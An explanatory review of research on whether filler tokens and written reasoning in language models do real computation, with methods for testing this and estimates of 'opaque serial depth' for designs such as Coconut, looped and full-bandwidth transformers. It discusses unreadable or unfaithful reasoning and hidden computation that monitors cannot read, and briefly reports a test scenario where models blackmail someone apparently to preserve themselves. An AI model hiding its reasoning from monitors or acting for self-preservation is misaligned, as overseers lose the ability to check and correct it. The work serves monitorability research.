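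*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) points out that scores on that measure may rise because reasoning makes the attempts more varied, so that one of many is more likely to be right by chance. Greater variety cannot explain why single attempts also improved.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that extra tokens let the model get around the depth limit of a single forward pass. But a fixed sentence adds only width, such as more positions at which to search for the fact. This text might also act as a cue. The comparison with a single "Let me think." does not rule out that a long stretch of apparent thought changes how the model answers.

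The content of the reasoning also helped, an effect Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They took the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and listed the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with this list than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it answered correctly after a list of the first nine but named the seventh after meaningless text.

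Priming can also mislead the model when the facts it recalls are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

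Wang and Reid found much less benefit from extra length. They gave six open models very short solutions to school maths problems, each stopping before the last step, and padded them to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points compared with the short solutions alone. Real explanations of about 139 words led to accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded solutions did.

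The two tasks leave different amounts of work for the extra positions, since Gemini had to find a fact with no help, while the open models already had most of the solution. The models also differ, with the six open ones ranging from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-32B. Many open models had already gained little from filler that researchers placed in the prompt.

### Wrong and unreadable reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained some models on reasoning about the wrong problem. The models had about 380 million parameters and had to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some learned from 500,000 mazes paired with correct paths. Others also saw the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before each path. For a third group, the researchers swapped these steps between mazes, so that each maze came with a search through a different one.

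| Training mazes | Test mazes | No steps | Correct steps | Steps from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled steps, which had nothing to do with the maze being solved, never wrote a valid search, yet they usually did at least as well as those trained on correct steps. Reinforcement learning did not tie the steps more closely to the answers. On mazes with random walls, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct steps from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A single mistake makes a search of thousands of tokens invalid, so the invalid searches weren't necessarily nonsense.

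The length of the search was also a poor guide to a maze's difficulty. For the model trained on mazes without loops, length closely followed difficulty on similar mazes (a rank correlation of 0.98), but not on mazes with random walls (0.02).

These results seem to conflict with those of Pfau and colleagues, whose models could not learn to use dots without help. One possible reason is that the model gets feedback on each of the many moves in a path, while Pfau's puzzles had a single "true" or "false" at the end. Irrelevant steps may also have taught the models about mazes in general, which might help even if the steps were missing at the test. After reinforcement learning, the model's choice of apparently irrelevant steps may also carry information about the maze that a check for valid searches would not detect.

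Ordinary language models rely on the content of their written reasoning. When Wang and Reid replaced one correct step in a maths solution with a wrong one, accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points. On general knowledge questions, accuracy was 9 to 34 points lower with a corrupted explanation than with none. The maze models did not learn to rely on the content of their steps because they were trained only on steps that carried no useful information, whereas models trained on meaningful text did learn this and so made mistakes when the steps were wrong.

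Garbled reasoning is harder to judge because nobody can check whether it is correct. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 study of 14 models, reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. The reasoning of Claude models was more legible. A comment on the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours* quotes a similar phrase from OpenAI's o3: "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

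The commenter doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, since a shorthand would be unlikely to repeat the same word, and compares it to the way a language drifts when nothing keeps it stable. The formula for the average push allows for such drift. If two words lead to success equally often, rewards don't favour the readable one, and which word the model uses depends on chance and shared weights. But drift in the wording doesn't show that the text is useless, because even a garbled word gives the model a position to compute at and may carry a result that the model can use but people can't read.

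Whether a trace is legible also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier work relied on people or strong language models to judge legibility, and that a trace can be coherent from line to line yet skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. A weaker reader might be unable to follow such a trace even if none of its words are garbled.

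## How to test whether a token is doing work

Reading a reasoning trace is a poor way to find out which parts of it matter. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, showed Gemini 2.5 Pro steps from five smaller models' mathematical reasoning and asked it whether each model would still reach the right answer without them. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, even when it saw all the reasoning up to that point, compared with about 50% for guessing.

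To learn more, a researcher has to change something and see what happens to the answer. Changes to the text are a sensible place to start because anyone who can prompt the model can make them. Tests that change or read the internal states come later because they require the model's weights.

### The forced-answer baseline

The baseline is the model's accuracy when it must answer immediately. The baseline test should use the same questions, solved examples and instructions as the filler condition, but without the filler. It shows what the model can do without the extra tokens, but not whether the model calculated an answer or remembered it.

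A token's effect is hard to measure when the model's baseline accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Baherwani and colleagues chose four-digit multiplication because most models solve over 90% of three-digit problems without reasoning, while five-digit problems are too hard for them. For sums with one fact, Brauer and colleagues first asked the model for each fact on its own and dropped any it got wrong more than once in four attempts. This made it unlikely that the model got a sum wrong because it didn't know the fact.

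The baseline may also contain a few extra tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt notes that every prompt included a small number of filler-like tokens by default, so the measured uplift may be slightly too small.

A much larger error can arise when the model writes the filler itself, as the results for Opus 4.6 showed. In an invented example, a model correctly answers 80% of 500 easy questions and 20% of 500 hard ones, so its baseline is 50%. When told to write dots first, it complies on every easy question but reasons openly on half the hard ones, and the researcher discards those 250 attempts. Discarding them raises the model's score to 450 out of 750, or 60%, even though the dots did nothing.

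Comparing the two conditions on the same 750 questions would remove this false gain. The same comparison wouldn't help if compliance depended on how each attempt was going, so researchers should also report what happened in the discarded attempts. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write its own filler, 21% of 1,300 attempts skipped the dots, 7% had the wrong number of dots and 1% contained open reasoning.

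### Counting the answers that change

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions with and without filler. It gets 400 right both times and 460 wrong both times. With filler, 90 answers turn from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong, so accuracy rises from 45% to 49%.

McNemar's test looks only at the 140 answers that changed. If filler made no difference, they should split about evenly between the two directions. The test compares the actual split with an even one:

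χ² = (90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 1,600 / 140 = 11.4

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7 times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0007). An unpaired test, which treats the two runs as if they used different questions, gives p ≈ 0.07 for the same data, which most researchers would not call significant.

Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so some answers would change if the researcher ran the same prompt twice. So even if the result is significant, filler may not have corrected all 90 answers. A second run without filler shows how many answers change by chance. In the test by Brauer and colleagues in which 135 of 1,500 sums went from wrong to right, p was about 0.0005, which implies that roughly 85 went from right to wrong.

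Trying many fillers makes a lucky result more likely. If 17 fillers were all useless and the tests were independent, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one had p < 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 17 ≈ 0.003. The invented result passes this stricter threshold. A filler that changed 80 answers from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong would have p ≈ 0.009, so it would pass if it were the only filler tested, but not as one of 17.

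The correction doesn't adjust the estimated gain itself. The best of 17 fillers probably came first partly by luck, so its gain needs to be measured again on new questions.

### Removing and replacing the tokens

Removing filler that the researcher supplied gives the baseline, but removing text that the model wrote is a separate test, in which the researcher deletes the text and asks for the answer. If accuracy falls, the model needed something to be there, but it may not have needed that text. It may do worse only because a gap where it expects text is an unfamiliar context. For example, models that had learned to answer after pause tokens did badly without them.

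Deletion can also miss text that matters. Long reasoning often contains more than one route to the answer, so removing one route may not change the result. Nikankin and colleagues therefore removed steps cumulatively, keeping each removal only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was still plausible enough as something the model would write. When they used the model's internal signals to decide which steps to try first, only 18 to 31% of the steps remained. A random order usually left only slightly more, which suggests that many different small sets of steps are enough. A step missing from one such set may still have contributed to the original answer.

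Replacing the tokens with other text keeps the number of positions the same only if the replacement has the same number of tokens. In Brauer and colleagues' prompts, a number takes two tokens and a dot takes one, so 50 numbers provide about twice as many positions as 50 dots. Baherwani and colleagues adjusted each filler to the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

If all replacements work equally well, their content probably doesn't matter. Baherwani and colleagues measured how much the gains varied across 17 fillers by dividing their standard deviation by the average gain. In one test of Qwen3-235B with ten solved examples, every filler helped, by 2.1 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the ratio was about 0.2. They regard a low ratio as consistent with extra computation, but it is equally consistent with a cue that any text after the question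 would provide. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the average gain is close to zero.

A replacement can cause problems of its own. For example, lists of animals made Qwen3.5-397B abandon the answer format. Researchers should therefore try several replacements and read some of the outputs.

### Moving the tokens and changing their number

If the gain disappears when the same filler comes before the question, the model was more likely using the filler to work on the question. But the filler could instead be a cue that works only right before the answer. To check, a researcher could keep the filler after the question and add a fixed sentence between the filler and the answer. This should weaken such a cue but leave stored results available. Putting filler before the question can also have an effect of its own, as rows of slashes before maths problems did.

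Varying the number of tokens alone can't show whether they support computation or act as a cue, so researchers should also vary the difficulty of the task. When a list grows from 4 entries to 12, there is no obvious reason a cue would need more tokens, but a model that checks every pair in parallel has 66 pairs to check instead of 6. A harder task also changes the baseline. A filler may seem to stop working on long lists only because the model can no longer solve any of them, so researchers need to test several levels of difficulty between the easiest and the hardest.

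### Blocking and transplanting

A researcher with access to the weights can block attention from the filler to the question without changing the text. If the gain survives, as it did for Qwen3-235B on multiplication, it cannot come from work on the question at the filler positions. The block has to cover everything before the filler, including any label that follows the question. In DeepSeek V3, for instance, the first fact was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", so the fact could still reach the dots indirectly if they could attend to the label.

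A loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model wasn't trained with such blocks and may be malfunctioning. Researchers can control for this by blocking an equally large part of the text that should be irrelevant. They also need to know how much scores vary between runs. When Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler tokens from attending to one another, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 48.1%. When they blocked the question instead, it fell from 50.4% to 49.5%. They suggest that the filler tokens build on each other, but accuracy with no block varied by more than three points across these runs, so the difference may be noise.

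Transplanting internal states from another question is a stronger test if the two questions differ in one value, because the researcher can then predict the new answer. If the transplant only damages the model's computation, the model could give any wrong answer, and there is no reason to expect the predicted one in particular.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied this idea to written reasoning. They gave Qwen3-4B invented facts about invented names, and the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each name it reached. They then replaced the internal states at one written name with those from a run in which that step led to a different name. The answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases. Replacing states at random positions did this in only 11.3% of cases, and replacing them after the model had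 given its answer never did.

Changing the written name itself produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a model relies on its stated steps. The transplant may understate that reliance, because they replaced the states at layer 8 of 36 and later tokens could still attend to the original name in the layers below. Even a transplant at the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases.

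A successful transplant doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain depends on the content of the tokens. If the transplant fails, the reason may only be that the model stored another copy of the value.

### Decoding what the tokens hold

Decoding comes last because it is the easiest result to overinterpret. A probe or logit lens may find values that the model doesn't use, and a powerful probe may compute the answer itself from information in the model's states. One control is to train the same probe on states from runs without filler.

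A value can play a part in the calculation even if the lens can't find it. When DeepSeek V3 solved systems of equations, the intermediate value was among the five strongest numbers at the filler dots in 94.8% of cases. The starting value was among them in only 21.9%, although the calculation depends on it. The model could read that value from the prompt, so the calculation didn't require a clear copy at the dots.

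The timing of a jump in the model's confidence is another weak guide to whether it uses a token. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), cutting the reasoning off just before a sudden jump in the model's confidence in its answer did less harm than cutting it elsewhere, even though the steps with these jumps were expected to be important to the result. One explanation in the paper is that the earlier text was already enough for the model to reach the answer again.

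### Testing single steps of written reasoning

Several of these tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether a 175-billion-parameter model used its written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. The full reasoning changed the answer in over 60% of algebra problems but in under 10% of questions in three science sets. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, although it affected answers more often there than on any other task except algebra. Text can change answers without improving them, so researchers should measure both how often answers change and how much accuracy improves.

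They also inserted errors into the reasoning. In a problem about television owners, they changed 24% to 20%, and the model carried the mistake through to a wrong answer. When an error leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have used the step, but it may also have corrected the error.

In a third test, another model reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the exact wording carried no hidden information. But this test can't detect information in features that paraphrasing preserves, such as the order of the steps.

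More recent methods let the model write the alternatives. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) sampled 100 new continuations from the point just before a sentence. It kept those that began with a sentence of different meaning and compared their final answers with those from continuations of the original sentence. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered most by this measure. Calculations seemed most important when the study instead forced an immediate answer after each sentence. A calculation may bring the model closer to the answer yet have little influence of its own, because the model would have made it anyway once it had a plan.

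Resampling is well suited to finding superstitious tokens. It can estimate how often the model succeeds with and without "wait", and the difference is what training rewards on average. But that difference also includes the benefit of any useful check that follows "wait". To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to delete the word and keep the check. Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence would mean about 14,400 per trace.

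A removed idea may also come back later in the same trace, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled until it did not return. In a test scenario where models blackmail someone, apparently to save themselves, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and their absence hardly affected whether the model chose blackmail. The paper also inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. These had little effect on the decision when handwritten, but much more when the model itself might have written them at that point. Handwritten edits often didn't fit the context, and the model continued as if they were absent or soon overrode them.

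Other methods score each step. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured the effect on the model's confidence in its original answer. They did this once with the earlier reasoning intact and once after changing the numbers there too, then averaged the two effects. For example, if changing the step lowers confidence from 95% to 93% in the first case and from 60% to 20% in the second, the score is (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. The second comparison can identify a step that the model could use but didn't need because the earlier reasoning already contained the result.

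Zhao and colleagues call steps with scores of 0.005 or less "decorative". On the MATH problems, these made up about 35% of Kimi K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps on the same problems reduced its accuracy only a little. Training a model on such shortened reasoning cut the average reasoning length from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of one third, not the 66% stated in the paper.

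Tokens can do work even when the score is low. Changing a number in a step leaves all the positions in place, so a model that used the step only as extra room for computation would do just as well after the change. Even a row of dots that doubled accuracy would score low for the same reason. Detecting this kind of work requires deleting the step or blocking attention to it.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deletes steps. Its score is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, multiplied by the share that can't produce the answer alone. If removing two of six steps changes the answer and one step is sufficient alone, the score is 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28. A trace that solves a problem correctly in two independent ways could score zero, since no single removal would change the answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) leaves the text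 unchanged, intervenes on the model's parameters, and measures the change in confidence.

### From results to a verdict

To call a token superstitious, you need evidence that its effect is close to zero, and a non-significant result alone doesn't show that. If the token changes whether 140 of 1,000 answers are correct, half for the better and half for the worse, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is about ±2.3 percentage points, so the token could still raise accuracy by two points. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points would take about 21,500 questions.

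Each conclusion applies only to the model, task and prompt tested. Qwen3-235B, for example, may use filler differently when multiplying numbers than when counting variables. The table classes mechanical side effects of a longer prompt as cues, because they also don't require the model to work on the question at the filler positions.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The gain disappears when the filler can't read the question, an equally large control block does no harm, and transplants favour the other question's answer | Computation on the question |
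| The gain survives when the filler can't read anything before it, or when its internal states come from another question | Cue |
| Mentioning filler in the prompt produces the gain without any filler | Cue |
| The model often writes the token, but removing, replacing or resampling it changes accuracy by less than a margin set in advance | Superstition |
| Filler helps only after the question, and harder tasks need more of it, but the weights are not public | Undecided, with computation more likely |
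| Deleting the text lowers accuracy, and other text of equal length restores it | Undecided between computation and a cue |
| A probe or lens finds the right value, but no one has blocked or transplanted it | Undecided |
| A few hundred questions show no significant difference | Undecided |

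## When hidden computation becomes serial

A model's computation at filler positions must fit into a single pass through its layers, no matter how many filler tokens there are. A longer chain of steps requires returning a result to the first layer, and a standard transformer can do this only by generating a token that depends on that result.

### How much a token can carry

A token generated from a vocabulary of 129,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The model computes that token from a vector of about 7,000 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold up to 112,000 bits, about 6,600 times as much.

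Both figures are upper limits. Text is fairly predictable, so most tokens convey far less than 17 bits. A network that has to tolerate rounding errors can't use every bit of every number. Much of what doesn't fit into the token remains in the KV cache, where higher layers can read it.

For many chains, 17 bits per step is more than enough. A model tracking a ball under five cups only has to carry forward which cup the ball is under, which takes less than three bits. A model comparing twenty half-finished plans has much more to carry forward, so it must either write a lot of text or recompute parts of the comparison at later positions.

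Depth, the number of serial steps, is therefore separate from bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry. A model can run a very long series of steps through a narrow channel if each step is simple, but even a wide channel adds no steps unless it feeds back into the first layer.

### Counting the operations

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable point and the next. They count operations rather than layers because one layer can contain much more sequential work than another.

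Researchers count a model's serial steps by treating the network as a circuit. Each gate combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the model's depth is defined as that of the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, a huge table of every possible input and its answer would make any model look shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so all published depth figures are upper bounds.

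Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. That takes 2 operations in a row.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights at the same time (1), adds the four products in pairs (2), and replaces a negative result with zero (1), which makes 4.
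- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products in pairs (2), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding layers increases it more than widening them does. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units would raise it only to 11, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes one more round than adding four. A third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, using *T* for the length of the text in tokens.

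| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

In the largest model, 52 of the 62 layers attend to a limited stretch of text and take 185 operations each. The other ten attend to the whole text and take 165 + 2 log₂ *T* each, where *T* is the text's length in tokens. Reading in the first token and choosing the next one takes another 52 operations, which brings the total to 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*. At the full length of about 128,000 tokens, log₂ *T* rounds up to 17 and the total is 11,662.

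Under this formula, filler can add little depth. Lengthening a prompt from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens raises the bound by 120 operations, or about 1%.

The figures depend heavily on the rules for gates. Sheffield and colleagues, in a Redwood Research paper of November 2026, allow any function of two 32-bit values as a single gate, and they get 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B where Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490. Only figures from the same method are comparable. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, their approximation is

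depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A 60-layer model with vectors of 7,000 numbers and a text of 128,000 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes bounds automatically, which are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, the program gave a bound of 4,096, and they concluded that such models are probably shallower than others. But that example had only 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, which accounts for much of the difference. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports later results from the same program that suggest the opposite, with bounds of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a slightly larger version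 without experts.

### Which steps are readable

The choice of readable points affects opaque depth far more than the choice of gates does. If written tokens did not count as readable, a model that wrote 1,000 of them would have 1,000 times the opaque depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people, or another model standing in for them, can use what passes through that point to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at what training rewarded there. If it rewarded little besides imitating human text, the tokens probably mean what they seem to mean.

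Sheffield and colleagues turned the second approach into a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. An output counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- Training began by teaching the model to produce material that people understand at that point, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a known function.
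- Nobody has since changed the model so that the tokens stand for a different kind of data, such as an encoded copy of its hidden states.

They add that training must not pass error signals back through the output as if it were an adjustable vector. Doing so would shape the output into whatever best served the next step, regardless of what it means to humans.

By design, the rule doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the text. Even garbled reasoning like o3's counts as readable, because the words come from ordinary language. A legibility requirement was considered but rejected over fears that developers would train models to write clean English that didn't reflect their actual reasoning. The rule was also meant to use a figure that companies could know in advance, and nobody can predict how garbled a model's reasoning will become.

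Training a model to do several written steps in one pass doesn't raise the opaque depth either, so replacing written reasoning with blank padding, as Huang and colleagues did, doesn't raise it. Opaque depth therefore measures the longest unwritten chain of steps the design permits, not how well the model uses that length or whether the written part is honest.

The measure can also be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, runs a small normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run takes about 100 operations. This adds 12,200 sequential operations to the total, although each run handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, because the model could not use these operations for hidden planning.

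Measuring only the longest chain can also miss changes in groups of models. If many agents that already reason in hidden states begin to exchange those states instead of text, the longest chain may hardly grow, but the amount of connected computation that nobody can read grows enormously. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking that amount as well. Filler would increase it, because every dot adds computation, even though filler barely lengthens the longest chain.

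### Latent thoughts and private vocabularies

The simplest way to lengthen the chain of serial computation is to feed the model's final hidden state at one position directly into the next, instead of converting it to a token first. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, does this and calls the hidden states "continuous thoughts". Each one starts again at the first layer, so it can build on the finished result of the one before. A thousand of them allow a serial computation a thousand times as long as one forward pass, without generating any text.

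A continuous thought thus enters the first layer as whatever the model has just worked out, which a dot cannot do.

Some methods stay closer to language by feeding back an average of several token vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. If the model gives "north" a probability of 70% and "east" 30%, the next input is 0.7 times the vector for "north" plus 0.3 times the vector for "east". Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still treat such mixtures as readable, partly because an earlier study found that only a few of the possible lines of reasoning mattered in practice. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such mixtures when it learned language. The same model would therefore count as shallow by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' standard but very deep by Sheffield and colleagues' standard.

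A channel can be opaque even if it carries little information per step. In Ramji and colleagues' *Thinking Without Words* (2026), the model writes an "abstract" chain of thought in reserved tokens. If the model had, hypothetically, 64 reserved tokens to choose from, each one it wrote could carry at most 6 bits, less than an ordinary word. But each token can still pass a result back to the first layer, so Sheffield and colleagues count every such step towards the depth.

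They also considered a simpler rule based only on the number of bits per step. It would require less judgement and still catch Coconut, but would classify the private vocabulary as readable. They argue in its favour that private vocabularies may need a much larger training scale to become useful than methods like Coconut, so a rule that catches only methods like Coconut might catch most of what companies would build.

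### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, run the same layers several times per token. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Recent examples include ByteDance's Ouro and the open-weight Nanbeige4.2-3B, according to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an article on the subject.

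Loops are appealing because they add depth without adding parameters. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a 2025 Google paper in which a block of *k* layers run *L* times came close to an ordinary model with *k* × *L* layers on a number of reasoning tasks. The article also describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that performed like one with 50 billion. The parameter counts make the smaller model look more efficient than it is, because each extra loop takes about as much computation as the extra layers would. Looping mainly saves memory.

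Running the whole stack of layers four times per token makes the opaque path four times as long. But looping alone doesn't make a model unusually deep. If a developer replaces 120 different layers with two runs through 60, the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues worry that the number of runs is then easy to raise, and that even doubling it is equivalent to years of ordinary growth in depth.

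Extra runs should also make filler more useful on some problems, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs about padding with repeated layers.

The 2025 paper on the 3.5-billion-parameter model also proposed a much deeper variant, in which all the loops share one KV cache. An early loop at a new token can then read what a late loop produced at the previous token, so results reach earlier loops without first being turned into a word. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the depth of this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

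Not every recurrent design has this property. Mamba, an alternative to attention, updates a hidden summary after each token, but the updates are simple enough to merge in pairs, like the instructions for moving cups. An equivalent calculation therefore needs far fewer steps in a row. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. They say the same of the related layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3, though they find its added depth somewhat concerning.

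### The full-bandwidth transformer

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published a design that keeps the written token and returns the hidden state alongside it. The input at position *t* is

*u*ₜ = (*W*ᴴ *h*ₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳ *e*ₜ).

Here *h*ₜ₋₁ is the top-layer state from the previous position and *e*ₜ is the vector for the token the model has just written. *W*ᴴ and *W*ᴳ are learned matrices, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each entry in the hidden state's contribution reaches the input. If the hidden state contributes (4, −2) and the token contributes (0.9, 0.1), the input is (3.6, −0.2).

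When the model generates text, the extra computation is less than 1% of a forward pass. Training is harder because each input depends on the previous position's top-layer state, and processing a text one position at a time would be far too slow. Wang and colleagues therefore run the model over the whole text in parallel, shift all the top-layer states one position to the right, and run it again with those states mixed into the inputs. About three-quarters of the training uses a single ordinary pass. When the rest used only two passes, the feedback became unstable over longer stretches. A third pass on 3% of the training batches was enough to keep it stable.

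The models have a billion parameters and 24 layers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after instruction tuning, for the version that used the most computation on 400 billion tokens of text. The first two tests cover mathematics and the last two cover programming.

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | Standard model, 1 trillion tokens |
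|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

With feedback off, the model does about as well as a standard one trained on the same text, so the gain doesn't come from comparing against a model impaired by losing feedback it had learned to depend on, which was a worry with Goyal's pause tokens. Because of the extra passes, pretraining used as much compute as 600 billion tokens would have, so a standard model trained with equal compute would fall somewhere between the last two columns. Compared with such a model, the gains are real but modest. On MATH-500, the lead over the larger standard model is 1.6 points, or eight problems.

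Before instruction tuning, the feedback also often shortened the written reasoning, which is consistent with some of the reasoning happening in the hidden state. The effect was weaker after tuning, perhaps because the model had learned to imitate solutions from models that had to write out all their reasoning.

Wang and colleagues state that their full-bandwidth design adds no depth in the long run. Writing *T* tokens with *L* layers gives a path of about *T* × *L* layers with or without feedback. The design still greatly increases opaque depth, which is the length of the longest path that never passes through text. For example, when a 24-layer model writes 420 tokens, the longest path overall is 420 × 24 = 10,080 layers in both designs. In a standard model, every stretch of 24 layers ends in a word that an overseer can read, and only that word gets back to the first layer. In the full-bandwidth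 model, the hidden state is passed back along with the word, so the longest path that avoids text grows from 24 layers to 10,080. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes written reasoning harder to monitor, and they suggest building monitors that read the hidden states.

Wang and colleagues' models may not have used much of that path. To rebuild the KV cache for four written solutions, which averaged 420 tokens, they ran three parallel passes instead of one step per token. The rebuilt cache led to the same next token at 99.88% of positions. Three passes are only 72 layers deep, so a hidden chain of hundreds of steps can't have mattered much to those solutions. But the models were small, and their training never used more than three passes. A larger model rewarded for solving hard problems might learn to use longer chains.

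The feedback sends the hidden state back to the first layer with every generated dot, so a hundred dots could support a hundred steps in a row, which they can't do in a standard model. This follows from the design, not from an experiment. Dots already in the prompt would still add no steps if the model processed the prompt only once.

The next table gives the longest unreadable path, in layers, for a 60-layer model that goes through 100 intermediate tokens or vectors before answering.

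| Design | What returns to the first layer | Longest unreadable path |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with dots | Nothing about the question | 60 |
| Standard transformer with written reasoning | A readable token | 60 |
| Looped transformer, four runs per token | The hidden state within each token, a readable token between them | 240 |
| Coconut | The hidden state | 6,060 |
| Abstract chain of thought | A token from a private vocabulary | 6,060 |
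| Full-bandwidth transformer | A readable token and the hidden state | 6,060 |

### DiffusionGemma

The reasoning of Google's DiffusionGemma turned out to be easier to read than you would expect from its design, which looks very opaque. It is a text diffusion model. It fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with random tokens and then revises all of them together, in up to 48 rounds, instead of writing from left to right.

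Between rounds, the model passes on the current tokens and one extra vector per position, which is an average of token vectors weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. Engels and colleagues calculate an opaque depth of 608,016 if these extra vectors are unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. In practice, this figure falls to about a third because the rounds usually stop after 12 to 16. If the vectors are readable, the depth is 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

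They tested which figure was closer to the truth by limiting what the vectors could carry. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and set all the others to the same value. Keeping the probabilities of just eight tokens, or only those above 3%, was enough to preserve the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests, so the model didn't need any other information the vectors might have held.

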